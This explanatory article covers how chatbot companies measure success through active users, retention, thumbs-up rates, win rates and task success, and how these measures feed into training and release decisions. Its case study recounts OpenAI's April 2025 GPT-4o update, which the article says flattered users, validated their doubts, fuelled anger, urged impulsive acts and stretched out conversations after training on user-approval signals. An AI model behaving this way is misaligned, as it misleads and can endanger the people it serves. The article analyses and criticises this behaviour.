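# How AI companies measure the success of consumer chatbots

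## The available measures and how they reach the model

A consumer chatbot is a conversational AI product for the general public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta AI, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Copilot or Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a language model, a program that has learned how to write replies from large amounts of text, and its developer revises that model repeatedly. To tell whether a revision is an improvement, the company needs a measure of success. It can track how many people come back, how long they stay or how often they press a thumbs-up button, or it can try to find out whether they got what they came for. These measures often give conflicting results, and when one helps decide which model the company releases, it also affects how that model behaves, including how readily it flatters users.

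### Counting people and minutes

Daily, weekly and monthly active users (DAU, WAU and MAU) are the numbers of different people who use a product at least once in a day, a week or a month. Google's *User stickiness*, a help page for its web-analytics service, sets the windows at 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days. Each company decides what counts as use. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), an active user is someone who sent at least one message in the preceding seven days.

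A person who asks a chatbot one question a week adds as much to the weekly user count as a person who talks to it for three hours a day. The technology analyst Evans, in *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, argued that social media had already shown weekly and monthly counts to be worthless as signs of a working product. Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect* points out that a company can also time its releases to lift the week it reports, which is harder to do with a month.

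Dividing daily by weekly users gives a rough measure of habit:

DAU/WAU = average daily active users in a week ÷ weekly active users

Multiplying the ratio of daily to weekly users by seven gives the number of days the average weekly user came. If everyone came exactly once, the ratio is 1/7, or 14%; if everyone came every day, it is 100%. According to Chen in *DAU/MAU is an important metric to measure engagement*, Facebook made the monthly version popular. Chen gives the usual rule of thumb that above 20% (six days a month) is good and above 50% is world class. One defect of the ratio is that it improves when occasional users leave. For example, a product with 1,000 weekly users and 300 daily users has a ratio of 30%. If 200 people who came once a week leave, the daily average falls by about 29, the weekly count falls to 800, and the ratio rises to 34%.

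Retention follows a fixed group, usually everyone who started on the same day:

Day-N retention = members of the group active on day N ÷ all members of the group

Some companies measure retention over a window of several days instead of on a single day. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, counted a user as retained if that person was active at some point between days 8 and 14 after the first day. Retention reveals departures that a count of active users hides when newcomers replace the people who leave. But as *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) observes, a company learns about these departures late and has to guess why people left.

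Time spent is measured as minutes of use per active user per day, or per session. Nobody can say in advance whether an increase is good or bad, because a reply that solves the problem at once shortens the session. A study by Nam, Salawa and Chandra at Google used nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using an internal coding assistant. Conversations lasted about 10 turns when the developer sounded annoyed, 6 when pleased and 4 when neutral. But these developers were at work, and someone who chats for company may well enjoy a long conversation. OpenAI publishes message counts instead of minutes, and these are also hard to interpret. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start. They had also doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, which makes growing usefulness a more likely explanation than growing frustration but does not prove it.

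### Asking people, or guessing from what they write

The thumbs-up rate is the share of rated answers that users marked as good:

Thumbs-up rate = thumbs up ÷ (thumbs up + thumbs down)

Most answers are left out of the fraction because users don't rate them. In the Google logs, Nam and colleagues found ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. On Meta AI, where a user can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got one. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users of Meta's experimental chatbot liked a larger share, 3.4% to 4% of turns. Hired raters who looked at the same exchanges agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes.

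With a billion users, even a 0.1% rate produces many ratings, so quantity is less of a problem than who gives them and when. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave them to say goodbye. A model tuned to increase hearts therefore learns mostly from those conversations and little from ones about tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why users seldom explain what went wrong, cites earlier work that found such reactions noisy, sparse and limited to crude acceptance or rejection.

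A side-by-side comparison gets round the silence by showing the user two answers to the same prompt and asking for a choice:

Win rate = (wins + half the ties) ÷ comparisons

A 50% win rate means users preferred the two models equally often. However, users compare single answers and choose immediately, before cooking the recipe or running the code. The test can therefore completely miss a habit that shows only over twenty turns, such as gradually coming to agree with whatever the user believes.

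Task success comes closest to what users want from most requests:

Task success = requests that got the user what they came for ÷ all requests

Companies can ask users whether they are satisfied or infer it from what they write next, since no button records satisfaction. *WildFeedback* (2024) found usable signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs. Dissatisfied conversations outnumbered satisfied ones by 13,582 to 5,447, perhaps because contented users tend to leave, though users who have given up also leave. Even a clear "thanks" is evidence only of the user's impression, and the answer may still be wrong. It is also unclear how to train on such remarks. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi tried to improve a model using the content of users' complaints and got better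 results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Two models, ranked differently

An example with invented numbers shows how much the measures can diverge. A company gives model A to 10,000 new users and model B to another 10,000, then compares the two groups in their fourth week. Model A answers briefly and finishes a request in 3 minutes on average. Model B chats, asks follow-up questions and takes 5.5 minutes. People in both groups make two requests on each day they use the chatbot.

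| Measure (all numbers invented) | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly active users | 5,000 | 4,800 | A |
| Average daily active users | 1,500 | 1,920 | B |
| DAU/WAU | 30% | 40% | B |
| Day-28 retention | 15% | 19% | B |
| Minutes per active user per day | 6 | 11 | B, if more is better |
| Thumbs-up rate | 88% | 91% | B |
| Side-by-side win rate | 52% | 48% | A |
| Task success | 85% | 75% | A |

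A company that goes by daily habit would ship model B, while one that goes by task success or weekly users would ship model A. The gap in thumbs ratings should not affect the choice. If users rate 0.6% of requests, the two percentages are based on about 126 and 161 ratings, and chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more about 40% of the time.

Which model has the higher task success depends on whether the company measures the share of requests solved or the total. Model A's users made 21,000 requests that week and got 17,850 (85%) solved. Model B's users made 26,880 and got 20,160 (75%) solved, at twice the minutes per solution. Whether B gave more help depends on whether the extra requests were new needs or the same problems coming back, which the table doesn't show.

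### Five places where a measure can act

A measure on a dashboard affects a model only when it informs a decision, and at least five kinds of decision can have this effect.

Training is the most direct way for a measure to reach the model. Developers first train a model to predict text, then teach it how to respond to people in a later stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training for ChatGPT. Staff first tune the model on example answers written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, **reward signals** score them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and developers decide how much weight to give each. A thumbs-up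 from users can become a reward signal, as it did in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew that update within days because the model flattered its users.

Retention is an awkward reward because it happens days after any single answer and depends on many other things. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model. Retention can still influence training through a proxy. The Meta researchers trained on hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to stay.

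Once a new model has been trained, a company can use a measure to choose between it and the current model in an **A/B test**. The company randomly assigns users to one of the two models and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference between large groups most likely comes from the model. OpenAI runs these tests with a small number of users after its own evaluations and safety checks. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", which could mean retention, time spent or both.

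A company may also use a measure as a **guardrail**, shipping a change only if the target measure rises and the guardrail measure falls by no more than a set tolerance. Han and colleagues used their predictor of hearts as a training reward and also recommended using it as a guardrail, to block any release likely to earn fewer hearts, alongside checks on safety and accuracy.

The **company growth goal** is further removed from the model. OpenAI had an internal target of a billion users by the end of 2025, according to a Korean news report by 문 (2026), *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*; it missed the target and reached the number in mid-2026. Such a goal shapes models through budgets and staffing, because teams propose projects they expect to help meet it. It can also change suddenly. In early December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to pursue "time-discounted revenue", according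 to a Bloomberg report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. Brockman described weekly users as one of several "proxy metrics" that need a second step before they turn into money. The new measure, the present value of expected future revenue, replaced user growth, which Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*, calls the metric the company had prized most.

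Finally, a measure can serve as a **figure for investors**. Social Media Today reported that the filing for SpaceX's stock market listing put Grok at about 117 million monthly active users. Fortune (2026) compared that figure with the 1.9 million who pay, or 1.6%. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* also announces record daily and weekly use while explaining how the company makes money. These documents aren't used directly in training, but managers who have published a number have a reason to keep it rising, which can influence growth goals and release decisions.

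### Selection without a reward signal

The AI researcher Daniel Paleka has argued that a company can end up optimizing for retention even if no reward signal includes it. Chatbots and coding assistants change constantly; Paleka counted five announced updates to ChatGPT in October 2025 and 92 changes to Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in the same month. Companies test changes on a fraction of users and roll out those that do well. They probably judge this by retention or a similar metric, because helpfulness is harder to measure and less closely tied to quarterly earnings. If so, they keep the updates that retain users, whatever the developers intended. If the updates were random, this would be evolution by selection. Paleka also compares the process to reinforcement learning in which an update earns a reward of 1 if it passes and the developer keeps it, or 0 if it fails and the developer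 discards it.

An update might pass because it makes the model more useful. The danger is that it might also pass because it makes the model more agreeable, quicker to suggest another question, less willing to admit ignorance, or slower to mention a competitor's free alternative.

The reasoning is sound, but it depends on a guess about which metrics companies watch and gives little indication of how strong the effect would be. To estimate the strength, suppose each proposed update randomly raises or lowers retention and randomly raises or lowers flattery, with a correlation ρ between the two effects. Let σ be the standard deviation of an update's effect on flattery. If the effects are normally distributed and the company ships only updates that raise retention, flattery rises on average by 0.4ρσ per proposal, or 0.4ρσk after k proposals. The shipped updates also cause random drift in flattery,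 in either direction, of about σ√(k/2). The rise from selection exceeds this drift once k passes roughly π/ρ², which is about 35 proposals for a moderate correlation of 0.3 and more than 300 for a weak one of 0.1.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, five retention tests would increase flattery by 0.6σ, well within a typical drift of 1.6σ. But each update combined many small adjustments that OpenAI had tested separately. If OpenAI had run a retention test on real users for every adjustment, there could have been enough tests for selection to have a noticeable effect. OpenAI did not say what the separate tests measured, and retention tests require many users. By the usual statistical standards, a test needs about 40,000 users in each group to detect a change of one percentage point in a retention rate near 50%, and about 4 million to detect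 a change of a tenth of a point. With smaller tests, more updates pass by luck, which lowers ρ.

The amount of flattery that selection adds depends more on how much the candidates vary than on how many there are. The best of 10 candidates is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is only 2.5 above it. Suppose flattery and retention have a correlation of 0.3, and a company chooses the candidate with the highest retention out of 10. If the candidates' shares of flattering answers differ by about one percentage point, this choice adds about half a point of flattery. If they differ by 10 points, it adds nearly 5. So a retention test does the most harm when an earlier step, such as training on a reward signal built on user approval, has already produced a very flattering candidate. In April 2025, the new training signals made the model more flattering, and a favourable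 A/B test contributed to its release.

Training also gives a measure far more chances to influence the model than accepting or rejecting finished versions does. Han and colleagues checked their predictor of hearts against 10 versions of Meta's model. Pass-or-fail decisions on all 10 would carry at most 10 bits of information. One of their training runs took about 10,000 steps with 128 items each, and the software picked the best of four drafts for each prompt. If every item was one prompt, the run involved about 1.3 million choices and carried up to 2.6 million bits, shared among three objectives. Paleka concedes that A/B tests have low optimization power and doubts that they had shaped models much by late 2025.

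In practice, developers study the winning version and base their next updates on it rather than proposing updates at random, so selection is stronger than the arithmetic implies. Guardrails also select for retention. A rule that blocks only updates that lower retention by more than one standard deviation, about one in six, still has some 60% of the effect of a rule that requires improvement.

### What a denial can leave out

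The claim "We do not optimize for time spent" is therefore ambiguous. An engineer may mean that no reward signal includes minutes of use, which would be true even if the company chose every release by session length. A product manager may mean that A/B tests target another metric, while time spent remains a guardrail that blocks any model that reduces it. An executive may mean only that time spent is absent from the company's goals, or from what it tells investors. It is similarly unclear which decision OpenAI was describing in August 2025, when it said that it does not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent.

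A company that denies using one measure may also still use a closely related one. It could drop minutes everywhere and still choose models by daily return, and in the invented example above both measures favour model B. OpenAI may have kept other uses for a measure it dropped as its top goal. Brockman's memo removed weekly users from that position, but OpenAI still plans to increase its 1.2 billion weekly users, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, according to Constantin. After the memo, an engineer comparing two versions of ChatGPT could have used the same usage figures as before.

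## OpenAI's GPT-4o: training on user approval and choosing by daily return

In its early years, OpenAI judged its systems mainly by what its own researchers thought of them. The night before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, asked the model ten hard questions and found about five of the answers acceptable, as the current research chief, Mark Chen, recalled in a podcast episode from OpenAI (2025). The company launched it anyway. By April 2025, according to the company and reporters, OpenAI was choosing between versions of ChatGPT partly by how often users came back, and one of the versions it chose this way was that month's flattering GPT-4o update.

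### How returning users became a yardstick

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, says in BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026) that it began as a demonstration OpenAI meant to shut down after a month. When people kept using it, Turley wanted to know how often. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 and later bought it. The measurement company tracked, among other things, how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month.

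Turley told the Times that this was controversial. OpenAI had valued demonstrations that impressed people, such as its image generator DALL-E, and colleagues asked why it would matter whether anyone used the product. Their question was reasonable, since a user count is a poor measure of research progress, but a company that sells subscriptions needs its customers to return. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

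Turley defends this measure by arguing that people return to things that help them. On OpenAI's podcast, he said that someone who comes back three months later must have got something out of the product. When the BG2 interviewer asked him to divide 100 points among the possible metrics, he gave all of them to long-term retention. In the same interview, he called helping users reach their goals the true measure of success. Those goals range from doing taxes to starting a company, and no single test of task success covers them all. OpenAI can compute retention for every user, whatever their goal, so it uses retention as a proxy for task success.

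The substitution works when people come back because the chatbot solved their problem, but fails when they come back because it flatters them. Daily return also favours uses that continue outside work. Turley recalled that ChatGPT used to be a work tool whose usage fell at weekends and in summer, and he credited web search and personalization with changing how people return. A person who uses a chatbot only at the office can return on at most five days a week, however good it is. A company that wants a higher daily figure therefore has a reason to make the chatbot part of people's private lives, where flattery probably has more effect than it does in office work.

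Daily return during a short test does not measure return after three months, and a company that updates its model often can rarely wait that long. OpenAI's release notes list consecutive GPT-4o updates on 27 March and 25 April 2025. If OpenAI tested the April version against the March one after the March release, the test lasted 29 days at most, so the company could not have measured the effect on three-month retention before launch.

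### Training on side-by-side choices

By April 2025, OpenAI had also been training the model on user approval for about a year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), is the main account of this. Low (2025) reposted a longer text of it as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and people liked it in large part because OpenAI had trained it on **user signals**. These are data from users' own clicks, choices and behaviour rather than judgments by hired experts. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked users to choose between responses shown side by side. People involved in the training told the Journal that OpenAI internally called learning from these choices "local user preference optimization", or **LUPO**.

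One of them described the method as training a model to copy users' preferences and then using an algorithm to "max out the score". The Journal printed no formulas, but developers usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning choices between pairs into scores. They train a separate preference model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. They adjust it until the differences between scores match the choices users made:

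P(user prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Developers then use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. This stage doesn't require users, so developers can grade any number of new answers using a fixed collection of users' choices.

Maximizing such a score can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose users pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, which gives flattery a lead of 0.2 points. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the weight of that penalty is β. Under the penalty, the highest-scoring behaviour is:

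new odds of flattery = old odds × (55 ÷ 45)^(1/β)

In this invented example, if 10% of answers were flattering before training, about 45% are flattering afterward when β is 0.1, and 86% when β is 0.05. The second model flatters users in most of its answers, even though nearly half of them preferred the plain answer in each comparison.

People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. OpenAI then put an anonymous version on LM Arena, a public website where visitors give two models the same question and choose the better answer, and it did far better than the company expected. LM Arena's comparisons are much like the ones OpenAI used inside ChatGPT to calculate its own win rate. The result therefore confirmed that a model trained on people's choices writes answers that other people choose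 too, but it didn't show whether those answers were better in any other way.

Users may still have been right to prefer a model whose science scores stayed flat. For someone who wants help with an email, a clearer or warmer draft may be a real improvement, while more knowledge of physics wouldn't help. But OpenAI couldn't easily tell which kind of improvement it had made. In August 2024 it announced a GPT-4o update that, according to its experiments and qualitative feedback, ChatGPT users "tend to prefer". It added that it would have liked to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem.

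Daily use rose as well. One person who had worked on the model told the Journal that the increase was "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump". OpenAI tracked GPT-4o's contribution to daily active users on internal dashboards and publicized it to staff in meetings and on Slack. The Journal gave no figure for the increase, and its cause is uncertain. With GPT-4o, OpenAI also gave free users access to a class of model previously reserved for paying users, and Turley credits that decision with raising retention. If the "wow" refers to a rise on the dashboards after the launch, free access explains some of it. If it refers to an A/B test between versions that differed only in their training, the increase came from training on user signals. The mention of statistical significance suggests an experiment, but the article refers only to dashboards.

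Because GPT-4o was popular, engineers kept using the signals when they post-trained later updates. Some staff had already warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

### The added reward for thumbs-up

For the April 2025 update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They wanted the model to improve in science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition, and they were also working on the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem of 2 May 2025 that it had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Chen said on the podcast that OpenAI trains the model to prefer responses that would get more thumbs-up, and that getting the balance wrong can make it more sycophantic.

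Adding the signal was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a model has only one total reward to maximize, so a new component reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

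A simple version with invented numbers shows how such a change can tip the balance. Let w be the weight on user approval:

total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × approval score

Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the primary signal and 0.3 higher on approval. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's overall advantage is 0.5w − 0.2, which is positive only when w is above 0.4. If w starts at 0.25 and two separate changes each raise it by 0.1, the plain answer still scores higher after either change alone. Together, the changes raise w to 0.45, and training rewards flattery. Engineers who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that the changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

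The published explanations differ slightly on the cause. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published four days after the launch, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The post-mortem, published three days later, attributed the problem to several changes, including the thumbs signal. The Times gave a simpler explanation, reporting that teams that examined the model found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

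OpenAI did not mention LUPO in either document. The post-mortem refers to side-by-side preferences only as something the company looks at in A/B tests. If the Journal's sources are right, GPT-4o's training had included a signal of user approval from the beginning, and the April update added the thumbs signal as a second.

### The A/B test and the testers' objection

OpenAI picked the handful of candidates that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried them on some of its users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI wrote more vaguely that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and it listed "usage patterns" among the things such tests measure. The Times is therefore the only source for the claim that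 HH won on daily return. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, took OpenAI's description to mean that the tests measured engagement time, which is possible but goes beyond what the company wrote.

The A/B test was a poor check on this training change because both the test and the training relied on user approval. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up will probably do well in a test that counts them, whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. Daily return was a more independent measure, since none of the accounts describes OpenAI using it as a training reward, but flattery can raise that too. OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. The results of its other behaviour tests had also generally looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that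 OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which staff talk to the model and judge it. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH had seemed off to the team. They thought it tried too hard to prolong conversations and affirmed users in exaggerated terms. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

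OpenAI described a much weaker objection. It wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that some were more concerned about its changed tone and style. Testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The two accounts are compatible if the team talked about sycophancy on Slack but never entered it in the formal test results. But the Times's account implies that the people who approved the launch could have known exactly what was wrong with HH, while OpenAI's implies that they knew only of a general unease.

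Both accounts agree that OpenAI then launched the update. OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to hold the update back solely because of the testers' subjective impressions, when the evaluations and the A/B test were positive. It launched because of the positive signals from users who had tried the model, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI therefore put measured user approval ahead of the judgment of staff whose job was to assess behaviour when the two conflicted. The evidence for this is strong because the company volunteered this unflattering information.

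The launch is weaker evidence about retention in particular. Users preferred HH's answers and, if the four employees are right, were also more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's phrase "positive signals from the users" could refer to either. Because both measures favored HH, the launch doesn't show which one OpenAI would have followed if users had preferred HH's answers but come back less often. Approval also didn't have to outweigh the scores for intelligence and safety, since every version in the A/B test had already done well on those.

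Discounting the testers was also less foolish than it looks in hindsight. Lambert points out that new models are often weird in ways that are hard to pin down, and that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky. The weight the objection deserved depends on the testers' record. If they rarely objected, it should have stopped the launch, but if they found something off about most updates, including those that turned out well, one more complaint carried little information. OpenAI did not describe their record in the post-mortem.

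The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical of OpenAI in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He argued that sycophancy was one of the model's most likely failures and not hard to test for, and that OpenAI had ignored the internal experts who noticed it. His point about testing also answers Lambert's worry. OpenAI could have given HH and the current model the same set of bad business plans and mistaken beliefs, and counted how often each agreed. Managers could then have weighed the approval figures against a measure of flattery rather than a feeling.

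### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In its release notes it described the model as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". This may well be a favourable description of what had bothered Model Behavior, the model's eagerness to keep a conversation going. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

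Some users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential. OpenAI later listed more serious faults: the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

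Chen recalled that only a small fraction of power users had flagged the problem and that many ordinary users hadn't noticed it, which may explain why the A/B test missed what became obvious to the public in two days. An average can hide the reaction of a small group. If 2% of users hate a new model and the other 98% like it slightly more than the old one, its approval rate can still rise. OpenAI wrote that it had watched early usage, user feedback and other internal signals over the weekend, but it didn't report that HH's win rate or daily return had fallen. When OpenAI withdrew HH, the model may still have been ahead on the measures that had led to its release.

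OpenAI restored the version from late March, which staff called GG, and said it had more balanced behaviour. But Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. They report that OpenAI kept it because an even older version would have lost the March gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not mention this trade-off in its post-mortem. If the Times is right, the rollback was a second decision in which measures conflicted. This time OpenAI gave technical ability more weight than a known problem with flattery, and user approval may have played no part.

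GG was again the default chatbot for hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases suggest that the choice of model affected users' safety as well as the chatbot's tone, although they can't show how many of the crises a less flattering chatbot would have prevented.

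### The promise to block launches

In the post-mortem, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or qualitative judgments, even when A/B tests look good. It also said that it was adding sycophancy tests to its checks and planned, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. Under these rules, HH should have failed. If OpenAI keeps its promise, the April 2025 decision is therefore a poor guide to what it would do in a similar conflict now.

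The promise covered the release decision, and OpenAI made no similar one about training. Mowshowitz noticed that the company never promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal and keep them only for assessment. It planned to weight "long-term user satisfaction" heavily but didn't explain how it would measure that. A measure taken over months would be harder to raise with a single compliment than a thumbs rating, but a user who enjoys months of flattery would still count as satisfied.

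OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and safety systems. It described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Many users disliked GPT-5's colder tone, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT until February 2026, when OpenAI was due to retire it, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

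OpenAI has continued to use user signals. In a December 2025 memo, Altman asked staff to make better use of them. In the BG2 interview three months later, Turley attributed about a third of ChatGPT's growth to improvements in the models. He said that part of this came from small updates for which OpenAI works methodically through a lot of user feedback, and that the results show up in retention.

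Much of the detail about GPT-4o comes from newspapers' anonymous sources, including the employees who described LUPO and HH's lead in daily return. Turley spoke on the record about the adoption of usage metrics, and OpenAI has confirmed the thumbs reward and the reason for the launch. Nobody has published how many people took part in the A/B test, how long it ran or how far ahead HH was. This decision also became public because it went wrong. If OpenAI's testers had stopped other popular versions before release, outsiders would probably never have heard of them. Some of the missing records may still become public, because 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI on 12 June 2026 with a subpoena that covers both sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

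## OpenAI's statement that it does not measure success by time spent

In a blog post of 4 August 2025, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said that it does not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent. It had withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o update three months earlier. Since the post, OpenAI has repeated the claim in different words, set a target for daily users, started selling advertisements, and boasted in a funding announcement about how much time people spend on ChatGPT.

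### The wording of August 2025

OpenAI wrote that "instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks", it cares "more about whether you leave the product having done what you came for". The first half rules out time spent as a measure of success, but the second only ranks it below task success. A company that ranked time spent second could still use it to choose between two models that solve equally many tasks. The Tom's Guide headline *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* went further than the post. OpenAI had not said that it used to optimize for long chats, or explained which decisions its statement covered.

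The word "clicks" is also ambiguous. Users click to give a thumbs-up or to choose between side-by-side responses, and OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4o on both kinds of feedback. OpenAI probably meant the clicks that websites count, because it wrote further down that it had "changed how we use feedback", which implies that it still used feedback.

In the next sentence OpenAI said that it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It was therefore still watching daily return, the measure on which HH had reportedly won in April. OpenAI ranked task success first but gave no formula, figure or method for finding out whether users got what they came for. It wrote that it was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term", and it has separately described a classifier that grades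 conversations. The one test it set out in the post was whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. Staff can apply that test to a single conversation but can't compute it for hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI added that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". Time here means minutes per task. Time spent can also mean minutes per user, or the total for all users, and both can rise while each task gets shorter:

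total minutes per week = weekly users × days of use per user × minutes per day of use

Suppose the average weekly user visits on 3 days and stays 12 minutes each time, or 36 minutes a week. An update then shortens the visits to 11 minutes but brings people back on 3.5 days, which raises the average to 38.5 minutes a week, 7% more than before. A company that chooses updates by how often users return can therefore increase the total time they spend on its product, even if each visit gets shorter.

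OpenAI announced two features that a company interested only in time spent would avoid. One was a pop-up reminder, shown during long sessions from that day on, which asked whether it was a good time for a break. Its two buttons were labeled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so neither mentioned stopping. The reminder's effect on time spent depends on how often it appears. OpenAI did not specify in the post how long a session had to last, and it planned to keep adjusting the timing. The other feature was ChatGPT Agent, which can book a doctor's appointment or summarize an inbox while the user does something else. This work adds to task success without adding time in the app.

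### GPT-5 and the effort to win users back

GPT-5, which OpenAI released later that month, was an early test of these priorities. It was less validating than its predecessor and pushed back against delusional thinking. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models in October and found GPT-5 better at recognizing mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. An MIT lab also found that it did significantly better in simulated crises. GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots, the weakness most closely related to time spent.

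Some users who disliked GPT-5's colder tone felt they had lost a friend. The Information reports that users were also disappointed that the model could do little more than its predecessor, and that ChatGPT's growth began to slow with GPT-5's release.

OpenAI's defenders can fairly cite this launch, because a company that cared only about whether users came back would have had little reason to make its default model less affirming. The launch is stronger evidence if OpenAI's A/B tests had predicted that fewer people would come back, because OpenAI would then have knowingly given up usage for a safer model. If the tests looked good and the slowdown was a surprise, OpenAI did not have to choose between its measures, and the launch is little evidence of which one it would have followed. None of the published accounts gives the test results.

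By mid-October OpenAI was changing course. Altman wrote that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and users could now choose a personality for the chatbot, such as candid, quirky or friendly. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack told the Times that he described the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever faced and thought the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

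This target counts people, so OpenAI could have met it without making anyone's visits longer or more frequent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October and 910 million in February. If daily users had grown at the same rate, they would have risen by 5% in under seven weeks. Either the target was modest, or the company feared much slower growth than it got.

Turley attributed the problem to how the model interacted with people. This diagnosis matters more than the number because anyone who accepted it would see a warmer model as a way to reach the target. The goal could therefore influence the model's personality even if training did not reward the model for increasing daily users.

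When the Times asked OpenAI about its aims, the company answered much as it had in August. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said that it was building ChatGPT to help users thrive, and that it watches whether they return because this shows the product is useful. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement". There is no public formula for this, and a count of daily users can't distinguish healthy from unhealthy use.

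A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) calls the phrase a "deceptive euphemism" for making the model more flattering and addictive, and claims that the April 2025 update was meant to raise this kind of engagement. The second claim goes beyond the evidence. In the New York Times's account, OpenAI considered daily return later, when it compared candidate versions of the update.

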